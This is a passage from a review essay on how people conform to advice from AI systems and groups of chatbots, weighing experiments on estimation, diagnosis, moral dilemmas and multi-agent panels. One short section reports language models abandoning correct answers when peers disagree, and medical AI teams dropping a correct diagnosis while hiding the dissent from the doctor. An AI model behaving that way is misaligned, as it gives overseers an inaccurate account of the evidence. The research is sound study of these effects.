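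Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, tested the second explanation by giving people two conflicting estimates, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. The 156 participants, nearly all of them Italian, saw pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds each, which is too short to count them. They then saw the two estimates and gave their own. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, so neither was more accurate. The AI's estimate was the high one for half the participants and the low one for the rest.

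Participants' answers were closer to the AI's estimates than to the human's. The average difference, as a share of the participant's own answer, was 26% for the AI and 31% for the human. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 of the 156 participants chose the AI, 21 chose the human and 14 chose neither. One participant explained that an AI has "infinitely superior computing power".

The influence lasted after the estimates were removed. Participants judged the same pictures before seeing any estimates and again at the end, without help. Their final answers were about 35 dots above their first ones if the AI had been the source that overestimated, compared with 16 dots if it had underestimated. By then they had no source to please, so they seem to have privately accepted the AI's estimates to some extent.

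In a separate experiment, Riva and colleagues showed 102 people eight Dixit images. Each came with two words that might describe it, one supposedly from a human and the other from an AI. The researchers randomly attributed each word to one source or the other. Participants rated each image on an 11-point scale with one word at each end. This time their ratings were closer to the word attributed to the human.

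Participants favoured the human's word only slightly. The two words sat at opposite ends of the scale, and the average rating was 4.74 points from the human's word and 5.26 from the AI's, about a quarter of a point from the middle. Because participants gave no rating before seeing who had suggested each word, the experiment shows which source they leaned towards but not how far either source changed their minds.

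A reputation for competence can lead people to follow a machine even when they could check the answer themselves. The Psychonomic Society's *People conform* describes research by Weger and colleagues in which people were asked to pick the job candidate with the highest combined score on two measures, and some went along with a computer's wrong choices. They suggest that people regard computers as the experts in arithmetic. If so, people may doubt their own sums when a computer gives a wrong one, much as Asch's students doubted what they saw.

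### The same opinions from people or from AI

Riva and colleagues had people choose between two sources that disagreed. Lee and colleagues instead showed everyone the same opinions and randomly assigned 354 adults in South Korea to see them attributed to either humans or AI. In each of eight tasks, participants answered on a ten-point scale, saw four opinions that were close together, rated each one's credibility, and answered again. The opinions attributed to humans carried common Korean names and a person icon, and those attributed to AI carried the names and logos of well-known AI services.

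Half the tasks were objective, such as estimating the number of blue shapes in an image or the length of a person's arm. The other half were subjective, such as judging whether an artwork seemed slow- or fast-paced, or whether a person in a picture made decisions cautiously or flexibly.

Lee and colleagues calculated conformity from the participant's first answer (Pre), the revised answer (Post) and the average of the four opinions (M):

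Conformity = (|Pre − M| − |Post − M|) / (|Pre − M| + |Post − M|)

Suppose someone first answers 4, sees opinions that average 7.2, and changes their answer to 6. Their distance from the average falls from 3.2 to 1.2. The index is the difference between these distances divided by their sum, which is 2.0 divided by 4.4, or about 0.45. It is zero if the person keeps their first answer and negative if they move further from the average. It approaches 1 as the revised answer gets closer to the average.

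The index differs from the share of the gap that a person closes. Someone who closed exactly half the gap would score 0.33, and the person in the example closed about 63% of it. A one-point move also counts for more when it starts near the average. With the same opinions, moving from 6 to 7 gives 0.71, while moving from 1 to 2 gives 0.09. This shouldn't favour either label, because both groups saw the same opinions, but it could distort comparisons between tasks if people's first answers were closer to the opinions on some tasks than on others.

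People conformed more to opinions labelled as AI, by about 0.05 on the index. This effect was small, less than half the 0.11 difference between objective and subjective tasks. Participants' credibility ratings cannot fully explain the effect, because it remained after the analysis accounted for them. Familiarity might explain some of it, since participants knew the AI brands but had never heard of the four people.

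Lee and colleagues found that people who reported more social exclusion conformed less to AI opinions, as did people who reported more loneliness. They suggest that excluded people may ignore AI because it can't offer them real acceptance. They had also expected feeling excluded to change how people responded to human opinions, because conforming is one way to win acceptance, but they found no such link.

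That explanation is speculative. Lee and colleagues measured exclusion and loneliness with questionnaires rather than inducing them, so something else about lonely people could explain the result, such as less experience with AI or less trust in it. The result is evidence against the idea that lonely people are the most easily influenced by machines, at least when the machine appears only as a logo beside a number. A chatbot that talks with them every evening could have a very different effect.

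### Why the split between objective and subjective tasks comes and goes

Riva and colleagues found that people conformed more to AI on an objective task and more to humans on a subjective one. Lee and colleagues expected a similar split, but the advantage of the AI label did not clearly depend on the type of task (the interaction was not significant). They estimated this advantage at about 0.06 on objective tasks and 0.03 on subjective ones, with a margin of error wide enough that it could be equal on both or absent on subjective tasks. Their result is compatible with a modest split, but they found no sign that people prefer human opinions on subjective questions.

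Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies presented their sources. Riva's participants saw a human and an AI side by side, which could lead them to think the AI was better with numbers and the human with feelings. Lee's participants saw only one type of source, so they had no reason to make that comparison. Riva and colleagues give the same explanation for why people in Salomons's study conformed to robots with Dixit images, where they had no human alternative. They add that participants in the later robot game thought the robots were about as good at it as they were.

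The categories may also be too broad. When Lee and colleagues looked at each type of task separately, the AI label had a clear advantage only when people estimated numbers of shapes, and not when they estimated a stranger's arm length or stride, although those questions also have correct answers. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense if people consider who would be good at the particular task, since computers are known for counting and people have a lifetime of experience with human bodies.

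Beliefs about AI have probably changed as well. Riva and colleagues published their study in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and warned that their results might not last as AI improved. One of their participants described emotion as "a missing component in AI". Lee and colleagues collected their data between November 2025 and January 2026, when many people had used chatbots that could discuss a picture. The two studies also differed in country, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show that changing beliefs caused the difference in their results.

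Lee's participants conformed less on subjective tasks than on objective ones, whatever the source. *Social Conformity to Bots* suggests the same pattern. On six economic policy questions, its students moved on average 22.9% of the way towards the bots' position, while their conformity score on the factual quiz was 63.4%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first measures how far opinions moved and the second counts switched answers.

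Informational influence depends on people believing that they could be wrong, so it may be weak on questions of taste, even though the answers are uncertain. Someone who finds a painting slow-paced can learn that four others find it fast-paced and conclude only that tastes differ. The Dixit players in the robot experiments were also interpreting pictures, but those in the 2018 game learned which card was correct at the end of every round, which gave them a reason to treat the robots' choices as clues.

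## Telling the wish to fit in from the use of evidence

A change of answer alone doesn't show whether a person treated a machine's answer as evidence or wanted to avoid being the odd one out. Researchers have tried to tell the two motives apart by fixing how much each adviser's opinion is worth as evidence, then checking whether people give some advisers' opinions more weight than they deserve. They have also had people answer aloud and in writing, on the assumption that anyone who only wants to fit in will write a different answer from the one they say.

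### Equally accurate people and AI

Zhong and colleagues fixed how informative the advice was. They adapted a task from *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016), in which participants play a junior doctor who must decide which of two illnesses a patient has. Sixty people recruited online in the United States each diagnosed 52 fictitious patients, choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. For each patient, they learned one symptom that only they knew about and read the diagnoses that one to three clinicians had already entered in the record. Some of these clinicians were human and some were AI.

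Vomiting indicated appendicitis two times out of three, and abdominal pain indicated diverticulitis equally often. According to the instructions, every clinician, human or AI, was also right 66.7% of the time and had worked from independent information. Participants chose an illness and rated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. They earned a small bonus for each correct diagnosis and another if their confidence was close to the true probability.

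Each clue is right two times out of three, so by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, it doubles the odds of the illness it indicates. Suppose the symptom and a human clinician both indicate diverticulitis, while an AI clinician diagnoses appendicitis. The odds start even. The symptom makes them 2 to 1 for diverticulitis, the human's diagnosis makes them 4 to 1, and the AI's diagnosis brings them back to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the human and the AI swap diagnoses, the probability is still 67%, because they are equally accurate.

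To estimate how much weight participants really gave each source, Zhong and colleagues fitted an equation to their confidence ratings:

ln(odds of appendicitis) = b₀ + b_own × E_own + b_human × E_human + b_AI × E_AI

Each E is the evidence from one kind of source, measured in log odds. Every clue for appendicitis doubles the odds of that illness, which adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and every clue for diverticulitis halves them, which subtracts 0.69. Each b is the weight participants gave that source, and b₀ is any general leaning towards one illness. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem exactly would give every source a weight of 1.

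The fitted weights were 1.41 for the participant's own symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice. In the example, the evidence for diverticulitis adds up to 1.41 + 1.00 − 0.87 = 1.54. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 1.07, which corresponds to odds of 2.9 to 1, or about 74% (ignoring b₀, which was small). With the human and AI swapped, the sum is 1.41 + 0.87 − 1.00 = 1.28, or about 71%. Participants reported a little less confidence in these two situations, 71% and 67%, but the gap was about the same.

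The human advantage is statistically significant but small, and participants favoured their own evidence much more strongly than they favoured people over AI. If a human and an AI clinician both contradicted the symptom, the probability that the clinicians were right would be 67% by Bayes' theorem, but the fitted weights imply that participants would be only 58% confident in them. Participants therefore followed the clinicians less than the evidence justified, rather than conforming blindly. Such underweighting is common in experiments of this kind. When Schöbel and colleagues ran the task with coloured balls and urns instead of patients, participants again gave more weight to their own evidence than to other people's decisions.

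The advantage also appeared in the diagnoses. Participants went with their symptom 84% of the time when human clinicians supported it and 78% of the time when AI clinicians did. The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced (69% versus 57%) and disappeared when the evidence was strongest.

### Whether the extra weight is social

Zhong and colleagues define informational influence as a shift in judgment that follows from an adviser's accuracy, and normative influence as any extra weight given to one of two equally accurate sources. By that definition, human advisers exerted more normative influence than AI advisers. But the definition works only if participants believed what they were told about the advisers' accuracy. Someone who suspected that human doctors are a little better than AI would also give the doctors more weight, but would be using evidence.

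Even a slight suspicion would be enough to produce this result. A person who accepted that the human clinicians were right 66.7% of the time, but thought the AI clinicians were right about 64.6% of the time, would give human advice a weight of 1.00 and AI advice a weight of 0.87. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have seen human advice as more valid, and that the result could reflect algorithm aversion. They also note that people may regard several AI clinicians as a single entity. A second AI diagnosis would then seem to add little to the first, and the average weight on AI advice would fall without any social motive.

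Another difficulty for a normative interpretation is that participants had nobody to please. The clinicians were entries in an imaginary patient's record and would never learn what the participant decided. Zhong and colleagues reply that people carry social expectations with them and apply them automatically. Schöbel and colleagues similarly argue that people can respond to the expectations of imagined others.

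Their medical experiment gives this some support. They told 40 students in Basel that a hospital's medical director and its junior doctors were equally accurate, yet the students gave the director's diagnoses a weight of 1.12 and the juniors' 0.85. But the students may not have believed that a director diagnoses no better than a junior, which is the same problem as with the AI clinicians. Schöbel and colleagues call rank a relatively weak way of inducing normative influence and accept that people may follow a superior for several reasons.

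Zhong and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 50 people, in which the sources' accuracy varied from 56% to 99%. A bar chart showed how accurate each source was in every case, and each case had either three human clinicians and one AI clinician or the reverse. This time participants gave human and AI advice the same weight, 0.30, compared with 0.72 for their own symptom. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the charts drew attention away from who was giving the advice, or that keeping track of them took too much effort, but they tested neither idea.

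An informational explanation fits the result at least as well as a wish to agree with people. If participants in the original experiment favoured people because they thought people were more accurate, a chart of everyone's real accuracy should have corrected that belief. It is less obvious why a chart would weaken a wish to agree.

However, participants in this experiment used all the evidence so cautiously that a human advantage would have been hard to see. In one case, three AI clinicians, each 65% accurate, diagnosed diverticulitis, while a human clinician and the symptom, each 55% accurate, indicated appendicitis. The probability of diverticulitis was 81%, but the fitted weights imply that participants were only about 59% confident in it. Even when the evidence made one illness 99% likely, participants chose it only 68% of the time, no more often than when it was 56% likely.

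They took some account of accuracy, since they followed the majority in 75% of cases when it was more accurate than the lone dissenter and in about 32% when it was less accurate. But with weights this low, a human advantage of the same proportion as before would be a difference of only 0.04, which an experiment with 50 people could easily miss.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude that people and AI have the same informational influence. They tested whether confidence rose equally with the strength of the evidence, whatever the mix of human and AI clinicians, and counted any difference smaller than 0.85 standard deviations as equivalence. They describe this limit as lenient, and in both experiments the margin of error only just fell within it. As they say, the test rules out a large difference but not a small or medium one. Participants may therefore still have believed that people are slightly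 more accurate, which would be enough to explain the original weights.

### Partners who give way

A cleaner way to isolate normative influence is to change something that matters socially but doesn't affect who is right. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* by varying how willing a partner was to compromise. Sixty participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence, and then saw a partner's estimate. In half the rounds the participant could revise their estimate, and in the rest the partner could.

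Each participant had four partners in turn. They believed that two were people they had just met and two were computers, but a program generated all four partners' answers, with equal accuracy. One "person" and one computer revised their answers a long way towards the participant's estimates, while the other two hardly changed theirs.

Participants came to shift their estimates further towards those of a person who had yielded to them than towards those of a person who had not. Whether a computer partner yielded made no difference. Participants relied more on a partner when they were unsure of their own estimate, and this effect was the same for people and computers.

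Beliefs about accuracy don't explain this pattern. Participants rated the yielding person and the stubborn one as about equally accurate, and thought they themselves had done worse than the stubborn one. If they had cared only about being right, they should have followed the stubborn person more, but they followed that person less. This supports the idea that people feel obligations towards a human partner that they don't feel towards a computer, and it is better evidence for it than the diagnosis task. However, it covers only one social norm, returning a favour, and the computers only displayed estimates.

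*The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) used a similar procedure with a computer and with the humanoid robot iCub, which participants met beforehand. People did not follow either machine more when it gave way to them, even though a robot with a face and a voice might create more of a sense of obligation.

But after the robot had repeatedly yielded to participants, their own first estimates became less accurate and drifted further from the robot's, as if they had stopped learning from it. They believed the robot could see their final answers, and there was no matching drop in how far they moved those answers towards the robot's. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people had lost confidence in the robot and were unwilling to show this, which would be a mild form of public compliance towards a machine. The evidence is indirect, because it depends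 on the absence of a drop and participants never gave final answers that the robot could not see.

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, make a stronger claim for normative pressure from machines. In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified images that people could classify perfectly without help, but many of the workers followed an AI's wrong recommendations. Their discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly explained this, and Liel and Zalmanson attribute the discomfort to the legitimacy algorithms have in a workplace.

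Discomfort is an ambiguous measure, because people may also feel uneasy about contradicting a system they think is probably right. The workers were also being paid, so they may have worried less about the AI's disapproval than about that of an employer who had chosen to provide it and might reject answers that differed from the AI's. Still, the images were easy, so the workers had little need for the AI's help. They also conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious real-life consequences, as one would expect if they had been going along with answers they could have corrected.

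### Saying one thing and writing another

Asch compared people who spoke their answers with other people who wrote them down. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had the same people do both. They randomly assigned 165 adults in Russia to four groups, each of which judged 18 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man can stop a runaway railcar from killing five people by pushing a bystander off a bridge into its path. A control group answered without outside influence.

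Another group answered on a video call with six confederates. Everyone spoke in a fixed order, and the participant always went fifth, after four confederates. The two remaining groups heard a single AI. Participants believed it was an autonomous system, but a hidden operator was playing recordings in a robotic voice (a Wizard of Oz design). The AI gave one group only its answer, and gave the other group a sentence or two of justification as well, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

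On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the AI gave answers that went against common moral views. After each dilemma, participants said their answer aloud and then wrote one on a personal form. Venerina and colleagues calculated the average deviation of each group's answers from a set of "predicted" answers and interpreted a lower deviation as more conformity.

| Source of influence | Average deviation | Spoken and written answers differed |
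|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| One AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| One AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The rate of conformity has to be read together with the match between spoken and written answers. People who sat with the human group appear to have conformed a good deal, but more than half of what they said did not match what they wrote, which suggests public compliance. Those who heard the AI without reasons almost always wrote what they had said, but they also conformed the least, so most of them had given no conforming answer that could differ from their private view. The group that heard the AI's reasons seems to have conformed nearly as much as the human group, while writing the same answers they gave aloud. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these participants had privately accepted the AI's view and revised their moral judgements.

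Interviews with 57 participants are consistent with this. One person from the human group mentioned fear of judgement and "some kind of social punishment". A participant whose AI gave no reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Several others in that group assumed the AI was badly trained. People who heard reasons more often described the AI as knowledgeable, and felt that their final answers were their own.

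The questionnaire results are less clear. Participants' mood worsened by about the same amount in every group, and the three groups that faced outside answers found the task equally demanding. If the human group had caused much more anxiety than the AI, the questionnaires would probably have shown some sign of it, although short questionnaires can miss such feelings.

The comparison between people and AI is also uneven, because participants faced six people in one condition and one AI in the others. Asch found that a single human opponent had almost no effect. The AI that matched the human group also gave reasons, while the confederates gave only their answers. A fairer test would compare one person with one AI, or six with six, and have both sides give reasons or neither. The experiment cannot show whether participants complied in public because their opponents were human or because there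 were so many of them.

The deviation scores are also hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues write that the predicted answers came from the control group, but they also chose the confederates' answers to oppose those of the control group. Taken literally, this means that a low deviation indicates independence, not conformity. They interpret it as conformity, which fits the interviews better, so the predicted answers may have been the confederates' scripted ones, but the article does not make this clear.

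The article is also inconsistent about its answer scale. It describes the dilemmas as choices between two options, so an answer could be at most one step away from the prediction, yet all three averages are above 1. The appendix shows a five-point scale, which would explain the averages. On that scale, a spoken and a written answer could differ by a single point, and the article does not define how large a difference had to be to count towards the 56%. It also does not report how often participants agreed with the scripted answers, so the results can't be compared with Asch's error rate.

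Even if Venerina and colleagues interpret the scores correctly, they did not show that the AI that gave reasons was as influential as the six people. The average scores for the two did not differ significantly, but each group had only about 40 participants. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as large as 0.4, almost the whole gap between the six people and the AI that gave no reasons.

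The gap between 56% and 2.6% is probably too large for vague definitions alone to explain. It is good evidence that people hide their disagreement from a human group more than from a single AI. The evidence that the AI changed anyone's moral views is weaker, because participants wrote their answers moments after speaking and may have wanted to be consistent. Venerina and colleagues suggest that such changes may last beyond the conversation, but they did not question participants again.

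### Whether reasons make the difference

A much larger experiment found that giving reasons for advice had no effect. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave a similar bridge dilemma to people in the United States and analysed the answers of 1,269 of them. Before deciding, each participant read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, either as a single sentence or with an argument. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unspecified "moral advisor".

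When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger off the bridge, 70% of participants who read an argument thought this was right, as did 77% of those who read only the recommendation. When it advised against pushing, the figures were 27% and 23%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results for the moral advisor were similar, at 75% and 78% when the advice was to push and 18% and 19% when it was against pushing. The advice therefore had a very large effect, but adding an argument had no detectable effect, even though participants rated advice with an argument as more plausible.

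Participants gave these answers privately online, so a wish to look agreeable in front of others cannot easily explain them. Krügel and colleagues argue that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant to resolve, so they welcome any advice that lets them escape and justify the choice to themselves afterwards, rather than weighing the evidence. In support, they note that participants who followed ChatGPT considered it less of a moral authority than the advisor but found its advice more plausible, although the wording was identical.

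If they are right, a match between public and private answers does not show that someone conformed for informational reasons. A person may sincerely adopt a machine's answer, and repeat it in private, because accepting it ended an uncomfortable choice. This motive fits poorly into either of Deutsch and Gerard's two kinds of influence.

The two experiments may have produced different results about the effect of reasons because they used advice differently. Krügel's participants received one recommendation on one dilemma, where either answer is defensible. Venerina's participants heard the AI give a series of answers that conflicted with common moral views, and when it gave no explanation, some concluded that it was not working properly. A justification may matter mainly when an answer would otherwise look like a mistake, though neither experiment tested this. Krügel's experiment had far more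 participants and a clearer measure, so its result is the better guide to how reasons affect people in a single exchange.

### Why some studies find more movement towards AI

Zhong's participants gave more weight to people, but participants in other experiments moved more towards AI. Lee and colleagues found that identical opinions had slightly more influence when they were labelled as AI. In Fu and Hanaki's (2024) *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. They relied more on advice from ChatGPT than from other students when an older language model had produced the fake text.

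One likely reason is what participants knew about accuracy. Lee gave them no success rates for the opinions or the names attached to them, so they had to judge each source's reliability themselves. The more credible they found the opinions, the further they moved. Many people expect AI to be good at counting shapes, and it is reasonable to expect a language model to recognise machine-written text. Zhong removed any such advantage by telling participants that people and AI were equally accurate. A small preference for people could then appear, whether it came from social feeling or from lingering doubts about AI.

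On this account, an AI can influence people more overall even if they would slightly prefer human advice of the same quality, because they often assume the AI's advice is better. The account would also explain why the human advantage disappeared when Zhong and colleagues displayed each source's accuracy in every case.

The type of task probably contributes too. *The Type of Task Matters*, a study of 245 people, found more conformity to AI in counting dots and answering some knowledge questions, and more conformity to humans in judging morality, opinions or beauty. Diagnosis is partly technical, but people may still feel that it belongs to a human doctor. Zhong's participants also saw human and AI diagnoses side by side, but Lee's did not. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could repeat Lee's tasks and tell half the participants that people and AI are equally accurate. If assumptions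 about accuracy are responsible, the AI's advantage should shrink or reverse in that half.

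## How many machines agree, and whether one dissents

Venerina's participants faced either six people or one AI, so the two conditions differed in the number of opponents as well as in whether they were human. Other researchers have varied only the number of machines. The expected effect of adding machines depends on why people conform.

If people dislike being the odd one out, each machine that disagrees with them should add to the pressure, even if it only repeats what the others have said. Asch found that pressure from people grew quickly up to three opponents and changed little after that. If people treat the machines' answers as evidence, an extra machine should matter only when it adds information. For example, five colleagues' recommendations of a restaurant are good evidence if all five have eaten there, but only about as good as a single recommendation if four of them are repeating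 what the fifth told them. Five chatbots that run on the same model are closer to the colleagues who repeat one person's opinion.

### How much evidence agreement provides

Statisticians measure this with the effective number of independent opinions:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make the same ones. The formula comes from the variance of the advisers' average error. If one adviser's error has variance v, the average error of n independent advisers has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel out. The effective number is the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally reliable.

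Five advisers with a correlation (r) of 0.8 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent advisers. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

In the diagnosis task by Zhong and colleagues, each diagnosis doubled the odds of an illness, so five independent clinicians who agreed would raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If the five counted as only 1.2 independent clinicians, the odds would be about 2.3 to 1, or 70%, close to the 67% from a single clinician.

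Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies, most of them released in 2025. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

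Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people on such tasks. That comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so mistakes shared by most people were not counted.

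The models' majority answer was right on 91% of the items where all nine agreed and on 63% of the rest, so it is still sensible for a user to trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one. The user goes wrong only by treating the nine votes as independent. How much to discount them depends on the models and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that compared pairs of chatbot answers, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

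Both figures describe models that answered separately. Agreement can be even weaker evidence when models see one another's answers first, because they also conform. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models that are now old. After six other agents gave wrong answers, GPT-4o, one of the models tested, missed 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 openly available models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13% of the time when the peers had no label and 17% when they were labelled as fellow AI assistants. Telling the models to reason step by step cut the rate for unlabelled peers to 7%.

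*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes cases in which AI agents working as a team had the correct diagnosis but abandoned it during discussion because most of the others favored a wrong one. The final decision then left out both the correct diagnosis and the evidence for it, so a doctor who read only that decision would not know that any agent had disagreed.

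### Panels of one, three and five

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba report two experiments with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. They predicted first, read the AI advice, and then predicted again.

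The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, while participants on their own were right about 64% of the time. GPT-4o wrote short explanations of how each tree reached its answers. In the first experiment, each of the 260 participants had one, three or five advisers throughout.

Three advisers helped slightly more than one. Average accuracy on the income task was 74% with three and 71% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

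These gains are small compared with what independent advisers could offer. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But the researchers had trained all the trees on the same 500 cases, so the trees probably shared many mistakes. Participants also did not always follow the majority. When five advisers split three to two, advice did not improve accuracy, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even split confused people.

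The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. The table gives figures from *More Isn't Always Better* for how often participants switched when most advisers disagreed with their prediction.

| Task | All three agreed | Two against one | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
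| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Five unanimous advisers had only a little more influence than three. This resembles Asch's result for people, although different participants saw the two panels and the researchers did not test this comparison.

Unanimity made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice. On the income task, when participants were initially right and most of the three advisers were wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if the advisers were split and 21% if they were unanimous. When participants were initially wrong and the majority was right, they switched to the correct answer 46% of the time after split advice and 90% after unanimous advice. These effects nearly cancelled out, so participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 51% after split advice.

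The researchers did not assign unanimity; it occurred whenever the trees happened to agree. The advisers were right more often in those cases, so some of the extra switching was justified. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids this problem. Its participants received advice from an AI that combined two kinds of input, and they could see the model's conclusion from each. The advice was right 75% of the time whether the two conclusions agreed or conflicted, yet people followed it more when the conclusions agreed. Both conclusions came from the same model, so they could easily have shared the same error.

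Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The person treats overlapping sources as independent and so, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it, counts the same evidence twice. The error is informational because the person is trying to find the right answer but misjudges how much the advice is worth.

Most of the conformity in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment seems to have been of this kind. Participants rated how pushy the advice felt on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group and did not rise significantly with the number of advisers. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. One participant explained that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". A few others said they felt they had to go along, so Tsuchiya and Baba conclude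 that both kinds of influence were at work.

They also tested whether human-like advisers would exert more pressure. Another 88 participants saw panels of three advisers with photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational style. In a separate check, people did find these advisers more human-like, but neither accuracy nor switching changed significantly. On the income task, for example, participants switched 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the plain panel. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

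### A single dissenter

Asch found that one ally cut errors to about a quarter of their previous level. A lone dissenter among five AI advisers had a weaker effect. It reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant.

Some of this reduction is reasonable, because four votes against one are weaker evidence than five against none. The table allows a rough check on whether unanimity matters beyond that. If advisers are equally accurate and independent, Bayes' theorem implies that three votes against none and four against one are equally strong evidence, because each dissenting vote cancels one vote for the majority. But participants switched less after four against one on all three tasks: 74% compared with 84% for income, 38% compared with 56% for reoffending, and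 42% compared with 63% for dating.

A dissenter therefore seems to do more than cancel one vote. The extra effect need not be social, since disagreement can be a sign that a case is difficult, and the dissenting adviser also gave the participant a reason for keeping their answer. Asch could separate support from mere disagreement by using dissenters who were also wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba could not, because their tasks had only two possible answers, so any participant who disagreed with the majority agreed with the dissenter.

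An experiment with chatbots shows how people interpret a group in which most of the machines support them. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agreed with the participant and one consistently objected.

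On factual claims, opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents objected, and least when only one did. On questions of value, movement was smaller and less consistent. This fits informational influence, but the measure behind the clearest results counts movement in either direction, so it includes some participants who checked the agents' claims and ended up more convinced of their original view.

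The participants' comments show that they considered more than how many agents agreed. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and considered the lone objector more independent. Others resisted agents that sounded repetitive or scripted, which they took as a sign of coordinated pressure. Lee and Lee conclude that people respond to whether the voices seem independent. That is the right thing to consider, but the participants had to judge it from how the agents sounded, and all three agents ran on the same model.

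### Pressure from a group of chatbots

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that extra machines can add social pressure. In the study, 94 adults discussed whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. Each participant talked with one, three or five agents and knew the agents were AI. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

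Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, either from a single agent or from three or five agents taking turns. People who cared only about the arguments should therefore have changed their opinions by the same amount however many agents spoke.

When the agents disagreed with participants, those who talked with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference is statistically significant but not robust. The number of agents affected opinions about video games but had no detectable effect on opinions about self-driving cars.

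Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had felt obliged to agree or had accepted the agents' view without being convinced. These ratings averaged about 3.8 with five agents and 3.0 with one. Ratings of how far the agents had influenced or persuaded them did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues conclude that extra agents increased normative influence but did not change informational influence. They suggest that people regard several AI agents as one underlying system, so extra agents repeat the view without making it more credible.

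The written comments partly support this. One of the 31 participants who faced a single agent reported pressure, compared with six of the 30 who faced five. Someone in a group of three felt like an outsider "for a split second" when told that all the others agreed. Another compared five agents to a clique at school, "kinda like mean girls but with AI".

The design may have exaggerated the effect of the number of agents. A host agent pointed out when the other agents agreed, and the agents praised one another's arguments, neither of which can happen with a single agent. The participants who faced five agents were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other groups. Younger people in that group tended to report more pressure, so age could explain some of the difference.

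It is also unclear whether pressure caused the change of opinion. Participants gave their final views in a survey after the conversation, when the agents could no longer approve or disapprove. Those who had only been going along with the group could have returned to their original opinion then. Some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had said in the chat, or may have been persuaded without noticing.

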